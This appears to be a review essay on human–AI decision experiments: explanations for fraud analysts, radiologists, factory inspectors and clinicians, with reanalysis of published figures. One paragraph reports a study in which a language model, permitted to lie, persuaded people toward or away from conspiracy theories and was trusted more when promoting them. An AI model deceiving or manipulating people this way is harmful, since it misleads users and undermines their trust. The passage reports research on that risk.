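In a larger experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between AIs arguing opposite sides than after a conversation with one AI adviser arguing for one side. There were 448 sessions of each. The benefit of debate was clearest among people who already accepted the scientific consensus. Sceptics' accuracy rose from 62% to 69% with debate and from 59% to 64% with the adviser, which was not a significant difference between the two.

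The same idea may help explain why ChatGPT-5's reasons worked so well on the law-school questions. The researchers asked the model to comment on every answer option and showed its text unedited, so a reader who doubted the chosen answer could read the comments on the others. The experiment didn't compare these comments with a defence of the chosen answer alone, so this remains a guess.

### Doctors who see reasoning or citations

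Doctors are trained to question a diagnosis, so written reasoning could be more useful to them than to online participants. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

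Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw its diagnosis with little explanation. The 7.2-point difference is only just significant (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists recognize GPT-4's errors.

The rates at which doctors followed GPT-4 offer little support for this. When its diagnosis was wrong, doctors who saw the reasoning followed it 30% of the time. Those who didn't see the reasoning followed it 25% or 31% of the time, depending on whether the brief text with the diagnosis was correct. The difference was clearer when the diagnosis was right. Doctors then followed it 91% to 94% of the time with the reasoning and 81% to 90% of the time without it.

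GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, with 80% of diagnoses correct instead of 75%, so some of the doctors' gain probably came from better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. In a separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, doctors still did better with the reasoning.

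The list of five diagnoses seems to have done harm. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, doctors gave it as their own 63% to 80% of the time. Listing alternatives therefore does not replace arguing against the leading diagnosis. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw Llama 4 Scout's answers with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

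The published counts show that this gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. The doctors' accuracy rose from 73% to 90% in those cases, but fell from 52% to 34% when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 87.5% of all the cases, so it would have done better alone than the doctors did with its help.

The doctors also judged whether the citations supported the AI's answer. When their initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw support. Apparent support was still a good reason to switch. When doctors saw support and only one of the two answers was right, it was the AI's in 121 cases and the doctor's in 23. The doctors had trouble spotting those 23 exceptions.

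This experiment can't show what the citations added, because nobody saw the AI's answer without them. The link between support and switching is also hard to interpret, because a doctor who already found a wrong answer convincing may have been more inclined to read the citation as supporting it.

### Ratings of written explanations

Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave explanations the same average rating, 5.5 out of 7, whether the answer was right or wrong. They rated an explanation alone well above sources alone, although they made more correct decisions with the sources. With DeepSeek R1, people called the one-sided argument helpful most often and the full reasoning least often, yet they judged the answers slightly more accurately with the full reasoning (60% against 58%).

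Finding a text helpful was associated with lower accuracy for one kind of text and higher accuracy for another. When people called DeepSeek R1's reasoning helpful, they judged 56% of the answers correctly, compared with 67% when they did not. When they read arguments for and against an answer, they judged 64% correctly if they found the text helpful and 51% if they did not. A two-sided text can help by giving readers reasons to doubt an answer as well as by convincing them.

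*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested rewriting a model's reasoning for readers in an experiment with 80 people. The rewritten reasoning seemed more useful and easier to use, but people's judgments were not significantly more accurate. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists rated the formats as similarly helpful, although their accuracy differed between formats. Ratings did match decisions in the law-school experiment, where people rated ChatGPT-5's reasons highest for understanding, clarity and trust, and also decided best with them.

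People can even prefer a system that misleads them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had a language model talk with 3,996 Americans about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could shift beliefs substantially in either direction. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people who heard the case against it.

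### A weaker form of the earlier pattern

Written reasons have a better record than highlighted words. In several of these experiments, people were more accurate with written reasons than with little more than the AI's answer. The earlier pattern is weaker with text but has not reversed. Most of the improvement came from people accepting more of the AI's correct answers, and only the law-school experiment also showed a large gain in correcting the AI's errors.

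The newest model in these decision experiments was ChatGPT-5, and later models make fewer mistakes. That should raise people's accuracy but could also widen the gap between them and the AI. In Chanda and colleagues' tests without doctors, GPT-5 with the same search system answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly. If doctors responded to it as they did to Llama 4 Scout, they would score about 86%, which is seven points below the AI instead of five.

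## Fraud analysts: two studies of one task with different conclusions

The results of an application-grounded evaluation, which tests the intended users on the real task, can still depend heavily on its design. Two studies of payment fraud used the same three professional analysts, the same online retailer and the same three kinds of explanation, but the researchers drew different conclusions.

The retailer's AI model scores every payment for its risk of fraud, from 0 to 1,000. The system approves payments that score below 500, declines those above 617 and sends most of the rest to analysts. The model is least sure about these payments, so its score isn't enough to decide them. An analyst sees more than a hundred facts about each payment, such as the shipping address and the history of the card, and an explanation might show which ones to look at.

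### A test with half the payments fraudulent

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts 1,300 past payments, about half of them fraudulent. The analysts worked first with the payment data alone, then with the score as well, and finally with an explanation too. Each explanation listed the six facts that had contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. To pick the facts, the researchers used LIME and two methods for models built from decision trees, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP.

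| Shown to the analyst | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

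The score made analysts faster but apparently much less accurate. With the score alone, they were right about half the time, roughly what they would have achieved by approving every payment. Explanations recovered five to nine points of the lost accuracy, but that gain was not statistically significant. The researchers chose the number of payments to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of this size.

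The 11-point loss from the score is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.08, which counts as significant only because the researchers used a threshold of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. The published rates also imply that 53% of the payments shown with the score were fraudulent, compared with 46% of those shown without it. Analysts missed most frauds in both conditions, so the extra frauds lowered their accuracy with the score. If half the payments had been fraudulent in both conditions, the same rates of catching fraud and declining legitimate payments would have given an accuracy of 60% without the score and 53% with it, a gap of seven points.

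The three methods often gave different reasons for the same kind of score. LIME and TreeInterpreter had fewer than a quarter of their listed facts in common, and one fact appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations. Analysts rated LIME lower than the other two for helping them decide faster, and they were significantly slower with it than with TreeInterpreter. They gave TreeInterpreter the most favourable answers on usefulness. Their accuracy was lowest with TreeInterpreter, but the differences in accuracy between the three methods were small enough to be chance.

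### What the follow-up changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues objected that the 2021 study differed from the analysts' real work in ways that could change the result. Only about 15% of the payments that analysts normally review are fraudulent. Analysts can also escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, which the 2021 study didn't allow. A missed fraud on a $2,000 laptop also lowers accuracy by the same amount as a wrongly declined $20 order.

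The follow-up therefore kept the true fraud rate, let analysts escalate and measured errors by their cost to the retailer. Each condition used 500 payments that the analysts had not seen before. The researchers asked about confidence in every condition so they could compare the answers with and without explanations. They also added two kinds of sham explanation as controls.

The researchers describe their conclusion as drastically different from the earlier one. Part of that contrast comes from their description of the earlier study, which they say found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Jesus and colleagues had actually reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant, and that analysts were less accurate with explanations than with no AI at all. The two studies' results on whether explanations improve decisions are therefore more alike than their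 conclusions.

### Counting errors in dollars

The follow-up's main measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue the retailer loses through wrong decisions, so an analyst who makes none scores zero.

To calculate it, the researchers assigned a value to each outcome. Suppose a payment is for $100. If it is legitimate and the analyst approves it, the retailer earns $100 now and, on average, $300 from the same customer later. If the analyst declines it, there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, for an expected loss of $50 + $30 = $80. Declining a fraudulent payment earns and costs nothing. Approving one costs $300, which covers the refund, lost goods, fees and the longer-term risk of attracting more fraud or a penalty from the card companies.

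Let *F* be the total value of the legitimate payments an analyst declines, *M* the total value of the frauds she approves and *L* the total value of all the legitimate payments. Then

percent dollar regret = (0.8*F* + 3*M*) / 4*L*

The published formula adds a weight for missed fraud, which the researchers set at −3, so taken literally, missing fraud would improve an analyst's score. The −3 is the revenue from a missed fraud, but the measure counts losses, so the weight has to be +3. With +3, the analysts' published error rates give scores within about two points of the published ones, even if every payment is treated as equally large.

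Three analysts who each review 100 payments of $100, 15 of them fraudulent, can have the same accuracy and very different regret:

| Analyst | False alarms | Missed frauds | Accuracy | Loss | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 5 | 85% | $2,300 | 6.8% |
| Lenient | 5 | 10 | 85% | $3,400 | 10.0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 15 | 85% | $4,500 | 13.2% |

The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. One missed fraud costs as much as 3.75 false alarms of the same size, so the cautious analyst is worth $1,100 more to the retailer than the lenient one.

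In the follow-up, the real analysts were between 77% and 83% accurate, so approving every payment they reviewed would have been more accurate. But the analysts' regret, between 8.9% and 11.6%, was lower than the 13.2% that would have resulted from approving everything if all payments were the same size.

The dollar weights are estimates based on data and on conversations with the analysts. If a missed fraud cost the same as a false alarm, the three analysts in the example would tie. The researchers' conclusions held when they varied the weights, but a retailer with cheaper goods or more loyal customers would need its own weights.

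### Slower and more confident, with no measurable gain

| Shown to the analyst | Percent dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
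| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and random facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score made analysts significantly more accurate, by about six points, but it hardly changed their regret. The gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 18.7% to 12% of legitimate payments, while analysts caught about the same share of frauds as before. Each false alarm loses the retailer only a fifth of the payment's value, so if all payments were the same size, this drop would reduce regret by 1.3 points.

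Adding explanations to the score made no significant difference to regret, accuracy or the number of escalations. Analysts had their highest accuracy with LIME but also their highest regret, which shows how far the measures can diverge. The payments they reviewed with LIME may partly explain the high regret. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, which mainly tries out simulated users on this task, calculated the model's own regret on the payments from four of the conditions. It was 16.4% on the LIME payments and between 10.2% and 13.3% on the others, so the LIME payments were probably harder to judge or more expensive to get wrong.

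Explanations slowed the analysts down. Compared with the score alone, SHAP added 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter added 14, both significant differences. These times include an assumed 600 seconds of a senior analyst's work for every escalated payment. Analysts escalated far less often once they had the score, so this assumption accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. It accounts for only four to six seconds of the delay from SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and the other ten seconds or so were the analysts' own time.

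Analysts were also more confident with explanations. They said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the payment data, 24% with the score, and over ten percentage points more than that with explanations. They also rated the information more highly. The retailer would have been wrong to take either their confidence or their ratings as a sign of better decisions. Ratings had the same problem in experiments with lay people.

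Some newer work on financial alerts still relies on ratings. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 professionals compared two styles of explanation for suspicious cryptocurrency transactions and rated their trust, the text's clarity and their willingness to use the system. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), evaluators scored explanations that language models had written about money mules, people who pass on stolen money through their accounts. They scored factual accuracy, among other things, which is more useful than checking whether an analyst likes the text, but such scores don't measure whether an investigator would decide better.

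### Random facts as a placebo

An explanation might change decisions simply because it puts something extra on the screen. An analyst who sees six highlighted facts may slow down and take more care, whatever the facts are. To test for this, Amarasinghe and colleagues showed analysts sham explanations in the same format. Some highlighted facts that a program had picked at random, and others highlighted facts that could hardly matter, such as the last two digits of an internet address or the seconds in the time of payment.

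The sham explanations served as a control for whether the content of the real ones reduced regret. The real explanations did not reduce regret, and regret with the sham ones was about the same. Without the assumed 600 seconds for escalations, analysts spent 11 to 15 seconds longer with the sham explanations than with the score alone. This was at least as much extra time as with the real ones, so the delay seems to come from having more to look at.

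The analysts' ratings distinguished real explanations from fake ones. With the fake ones, their confidence dropped back to about the level they had reported with the score alone, and they rated the available information well below how they had rated the payment data alone, even though they still had that data and the score. But the real explanations, which they rated higher, didn't lead to measurably better decisions.

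These ratings also help address a weakness in the design. The conditions ran in a fixed order, with the payment data first and the sham explanations last, so practice alone could have caused the rise in confidence during the experiment. But confidence fell with the sham explanations, and practice would have kept it high to the end.

### Whether the design caused the different results

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly trivial choices in an experiment can produce misleading results. Their comparison is less clear evidence for this than it seems, because they changed the fraud rate, the options, the measure and the payments at once.

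The published figures allow a rough check on two of these changes. If only 15% of the payments in the 2021 study had been fraudulent, and the analysts had still caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of legitimate payments, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the payment data, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. The artificial fraud rate therefore affected one of the study's main findings. Analysts were most accurate without any AI when half the payments were fraudulent, but at the real rate they would have been slightly more accurate with explanations.

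Regret can be estimated in the same way if all payments are the same size. The estimates are 11.6% with the payment data, 13.8% with the score and between 11.5% and 12.4% with explanations. The score alone is still the worst condition, whereas it was the best in the follow-up. The new fraud rate and the new measure can't explain that reversal, so the analysts behaved differently the second time, the payments differed in some other way, or the reversal was due to chance.

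Analysts may behave differently when the share of fraudulent payments changes. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin images, describes a well-known tendency for people to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, and usually to raise fewer false alarms. People may also need feedback before they adjust. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both experts and novices adapted to a new share of abnormal blood cells only when they received it. Fraud analysts used to a 15% rate might have gone on approving most payments when half were fraudulent, and in 2021 they did miss most of the frauds.

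But this effect can't be the main reason for the difference between the studies. In every condition both studies shared, the analysts caught a larger share of the frauds in the follow-up, where fraud was rarer. The follow-up counted escalated payments as correct, which would have raised that share, but the rarity of fraud should have lowered it.

Chance could plausibly explain the disagreement. With the fraud rate set at 15% for both studies, the score lowered accuracy by about five percentage points in the 2021 study and raised it by about six in the follow-up. These effects are roughly two standard errors apart, so the difference is only borderline significant. Even this result assumes that the decisions were independent, although the same three people made all of them.

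### How much three analysts can establish

The follow-up found no benefit from SHAP, but its results are also compatible with a moderate one. Martin and colleagues report 90% confidence intervals for the analysts' regret of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. Combining these suggests that SHAP could have done anything from reducing regret by about 2.4 percentage points to increasing it by about 3.4. A reduction of 2.4 points would save the retailer about a quarter of its losses from wrong decisions, though the study gives no reason to expect such a saving.

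The same uncertainty makes it unclear whether the analysts and the model together outperformed either alone. In this reanalysis, the analysts' regret was 9.2% on the payments they saw with only the score, compared with 13.3% for the model alone. But the intervals overlap, and the analysts did about as well without the model.

Only three analysts were available for this work. Chen and Talwalkar, two of the researchers on the follow-up, mention that it was logistically difficult to run a study with analysts who had to take time from their daily work. The researchers randomly assigned payments, rather than analysts, to conditions and checked that the differences in speed remained after accounting for differences between the analysts. This supports conclusions about these three people but can't show how a fourth would respond, and one analyst with an unusual way of using explanations makes up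 a third of the sample.

Randomly assigning payments doesn't protect against the effects of the fixed order. SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw in the follow-up, and the researchers suggest that by the end the analysts had learned to ignore explanations that didn't help. The analysts had also taken part in the 2021 study, so they may have started with an opinion of all three methods. With more participants, each person can see just one condition. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) divided 167 people into three groups to sort suspicious emails, and one group saw an AI's verdict with a short reason. That design avoids order effects, but no group saw the verdict without the reason, so the study can't isolate the explanation's effect.

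Both fraud studies used historical payments, and the analysts knew that a mistake would not cost anyone money. In interviews after the follow-up, analysts there said they missed the regular feedback they get at work. Over several months of feedback, they might have learned which explanations to trust, or learned to stop reading them. A direct test would compare the same people's decisions at work and in a study, which neither fraud study could do. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) made this comparison with nine radiologists who had read mammograms in the clinic and later reread them for the study.

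Finally, both studies tested one model at one retailer, with explanations in a single format, though there is some support from elsewhere. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) also found no significant difference in how well people judged a classifier's alerts with and without SHAP. Participants' comments suggested that the explanations affected their reasoning, but that the model's confidence was still one of their main sources of evidence.

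### Realism and the size of a study

These studies are better evidence about fraud review than an experiment in which online workers guess a model's output, because the analysts knew the task and the follow-up measured something the retailer cares about. But a study with three participants may be too small to give a precise result, even if it is realistic and addresses the right question. A finding of no difference is more informative when it comes from groups as large as those in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

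The label "application-grounded" does not guarantee that a study is realistic in the ways that matter. The 2021 study had real analysts, a working model and real payments, but its fraud rate differed from the one analysts actually face, and this made decisions without AI look better relative to decisions with explanations. Readers of such a study should check how often the rare cases appeared, which errors counted most and what participants could do when they were unsure.

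Based on the follow-up, the retailer has little reason to add these explanations to every payment, since they take time and their benefit is unproven. But this conclusion doesn't extend to all explanations for fraud analysts, because the experiment didn't test the help that analysts asked for in the interviews. They wanted to know how the highlighted facts had figured in past decisions, and they wanted the screen rearranged to make the relevant information easier to find.

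## Doctors and factory workers deciding with explanations

The fraud studies relied on three analysts. Experiments with doctors and factory workers have recruited dozens or hundreds of professionals, enough to measure more precisely what an explanation adds to an AI's recommendation. Explanations usually improved doctors' accuracy by less than five percentage points, but at one electronics factory they eliminated most of the workers' errors.

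### Heatmaps of circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues ran the factory experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. They recruited all 56 available workers from one shift and kept the 48 who finished on time and didn't approve every product. These workers averaged almost 14 years of experience. They had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 stored images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component.

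An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Everyone also saw a picture of a faultless board. Some workers, chosen at random, saw a heatmap as well, which highlighted where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. The others formed an AI-only baseline.

In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 stored chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Again, some saw only the AI's score and others also saw a heatmap.

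The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards that people rejected and the share of good boards that they approved. It gives defective boards, which were rare, as much weight as good ones. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published figures.

| | Balanced accuracy | Defects or lesions caught | False alarms | Correct AI verdicts followed | Wrong AI verdicts overruled |
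|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: AI alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | 1.7% | n/a | n/a |
| Factory: score | 88.6% | 82.0% | 4.8% | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory: score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 0.4% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiology: AI alone | 82.2% | 71.4% | 7.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Radiology: score | 79.1% | 90.4% | 32.2% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiology: score and heatmap | 83.8% | 90.4% | 22.8% | 82.1% | 50.8% |

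The published rates imply that the factory AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. With the score alone, the average worker corrected four of these errors but overruled the AI on almost 13 boards it had judged correctly, so the AI alone would have made fewer errors. The average worker with a heatmap corrected nearly all five errors and overruled fewer than three correct verdicts. About three quarters of the workers with heatmaps had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

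Most of the improvement therefore came from workers no longer rejecting good advice. The heatmaps also seem to have helped them catch the AI's errors, but the evidence comes from just five images, and another five might have given a different result.

Everyone in the factory experiment worked with the AI, so it can't strictly establish complementary performance. Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with 430 people recruited online, some of whom worked without AI. People with heatmaps did significantly better than those without AI.

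### Why heatmaps worked in the factory

The online participants had no experience inspecting circuit boards, yet heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the factory workers' 7.7. Expertise therefore can't be the main reason the heatmaps helped.

A more likely reason is that people could check the heatmap by eye. If it highlighted one corner of a board, a worker could compare that corner with the same corner in the picture of the faultless board to see whether a component was missing. If the two corners looked the same, the AI was probably wrong.

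The heatmap also showed people where to look, so they didn't have to search the whole board in the roughly ten seconds they had for each image. This alone might have helped them, even if the heatmap had revealed nothing about why the AI gave its score. The experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing where to look from the benefit of understanding the score. One way to separate them would be to give some workers unlimited time, so that they could search every board thoroughly without a heatmap.

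A chest X-ray is harder to check, because lesions are often small and there is no healthy image of the same chest to compare it with. Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct verdicts, but also more of its wrong ones. Without heatmaps, they accepted correct verdicts 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With heatmaps, the gap was 33 points, so they were only slightly better at telling the two apart. In the factory, the same gap grew from 80 points to 96.

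The radiologists thus improved mostly by agreeing more often with an AI that was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. Online participants in earlier experiments had responded similarly to explanations. The improvement was still useful, since false alarms fell by almost a third and the radiologists found as many lesions as before.

The radiologists with heatmaps had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI but judged fewer of the X-rays correctly (79%, compared with 90%). On average, they found about one more lesion than the AI did and raised about seven more false alarms. A hospital might accept more false alarms to find another lesion, because a missed lesion can be cancer, while a false alarm may lead only to another scan.

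Factory workers made better decisions with heatmaps, but their ratings of the AI's usefulness would not have predicted this. In the questionnaire published with Senoner and colleagues' preprint, workers rated how useful they would find the AI in their job at 5.27 out of 7 with the score alone and 5.23 with heatmaps. When asked how the AI had performed compared with their expectations, workers rated it higher with heatmaps (6.08) than without them (5.00). Radiologists also made better decisions with heatmaps, but their answers to the same question were almost identical in the two groups (4.49 and 4.48).

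### Respiratory failure and a biased AI

Heatmaps did not keep hospital clinicians from being misled by an AI that researchers had deliberately made unreliable. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes this experiment, which Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each participant saw nine cases, according to The Hospitalist. When the AI's predictions appeared, 226 participants also saw a heatmap of the patient's chest X-ray and 231 did not.

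Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. An accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased AIs had learned misleading shortcuts. For example, one gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from this.

Some of these heatmaps highlighted clearly irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as bones with low density. To benefit from such a heatmap, a doctor had to notice that the AI was relying on bone, remember that bones become less dense with age, and conclude that the AI was using age as a shortcut. The factory workers only had to look at the highlighted spot.

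Senoner and colleagues suggest that Jabbour's participants gained little from the accurate AI's heatmaps because they had also seen the biased AI's heatmaps, which may have lowered their trust. That is possible, but people who use an AI at work will also see it make mistakes, so an explanation that helps only people who haven't seen any would soon stop helping.

Other experiments have the opposite problem because they include no AI errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explained advice, but all the advice was correct, so participants could have improved simply by following it more often. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends that future studies include different kinds of AI error.

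### Melanoma: more confidence, perhaps slightly better diagnoses

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to make explanations easier for specialists to check. Ordinary heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced an AI's diagnosis, but doctors have to guess which features mattered there. The AI in this study named features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlined them on the image.

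The 116 clinicians had to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant. With explanations, clinicians agreed with the AI slightly more often overall. They also accepted 68% of its wrong diagnoses, up from 63% without them, though that difference could be due to chance.

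Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%. Both figures overstate the changes. The average confidence score rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8, which is less than 4%. The researchers seem to have averaged the percentage changes for each image, which exaggerates increases. If one score doubles from 4 to 8 and another halves from 8 to 4, the average change is +25%, even though the average score stays the same.

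The explanations may not have caused the whole increase either, because clinicians saw the AI's confidence for the first time in the same phase. However, this information had no visible effect on their trust, since they trusted the AI's uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones.

A follow-up by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a clearer gain in accuracy. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with a similar AI. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant difference. However, they always saw the explanations second and on the same images, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again.

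The results of the two melanoma studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the first, 52 clinicians improved with explanations and 34 got worse. In the second, 34 improved and 20 got worse. By a rough calculation from the published p-values, the two average gains differ by only 1.3 standard errors, and both results are compatible with a true gain of about two percentage points.

In the follow-up, the researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes because they wanted a more objective measure than self-reported trust. The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI and when the lesion was complex, which Chanda and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. This suggests that the doctors were examining the cases they disagreed about, though eye tracking can't show whether they reasoned well.

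### Sepsis treatment, where the right dose is uncertain

Whether a circuit board works has a clear answer, but doctors often disagree about how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how much explanations influenced doctors' prescriptions rather than whether the prescriptions were right.

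In one study, 86 intensive-care doctors each read 16 cases and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For some cases, doctors saw only the patient's details. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the doses an AI suggested, or the AI's doses with a list of the facts that most influenced it.

When doctors saw the AI's suggestion, their fluid prescriptions differed by 90 millilitres an hour from the average dose that doctors chose without help. When they also saw the explanation, the difference was 85. For the vasopressor, the difference was the same with or without the explanation. Explanations therefore had no measurable influence beyond that of the suggestion.

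Some doctors said the facts the AI listed made no physiological sense as reasons for the dose. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma, because an AI may be valuable for finding patterns that doctors miss, but doctors may reject an explanation based on a pattern they don't recognise. They also suggest that doctors may have already followed the AI as far as they were willing to before seeing any explanation, or may have settled early on a habit of using or ignoring the explanations.

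After the experiment, doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings did not prescribe doses closer to the ones the AI suggested with an explanation. The researchers conclude that self-reports may be a poor way to evaluate explanations for clinicians.

This evidence is useful, but closeness to the AI's dose is an imperfect measure of influence. A doctor who would have chosen nearly the same dose anyway appears to have followed the AI, while one who changed her dose considerably but moved only halfway to the AI's appears to have resisted it. The experiment also can't show whether ratings predict good treatment. A doctor might find an explanation useful because it convinced her to ignore a bad suggestion.

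Recording the dose before and after the doctor sees the advice gives a more direct measure. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) did this in a physical simulation. Doctors changed 105 of 228 prescriptions (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion, but this doesn't show how many of the changes were caused by an explanation.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, also judged the quality of the decisions. They first compared an AI's recommendations with the treatment 6,928 patients had received. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 American critical-care physicians to make six complex decisions. Each physician received one of three types of advice.

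Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. Always following the AI would have led to the optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time, so these physicians were able to reject much of the bad advice. Physicians given less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment 42.9% of the time. Clinicians therefore don't necessarily need a detailed explanation to reject bad advice, and leaving more of the reasoning to them doesn't necessarily improve their decisions.

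### Mixed results across clinical studies

A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with an AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives every study equal weight, although a small study can easily miss a gain of one or two percentage points.

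The review found equally mixed results for attitudes such as trust, which rose in four studies, fell in three and did not change in three. A fall in trust can be a good sign. In two of the studies, clinicians trusted or understood the AI less when it explained incorrect advice, which may have made them less likely to accept that advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of the studies it reviewed, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant. In another, a survey, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for trust and understandability, but the study didn't test whether the heatmaps improved their decisions.

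### From stored cases to live work

All the accuracy figures for explanations in this section come from written cases or stored images. These are useful because the researcher usually knows the right answer, can show every participant the same cases and can include enough AI errors to measure overreliance. Random assignment then lets the researcher attribute a difference in decisions to the explanation.

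But that difference may not be the same size in daily work. In both of Senoner and colleagues' experiments, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, more than the participants would normally see. The researchers point out that the comparison is fair because people with and without heatmaps saw the same images. A factory manager would still need to know how large the difference is at the normal defect rate, which the experiments didn't measure.

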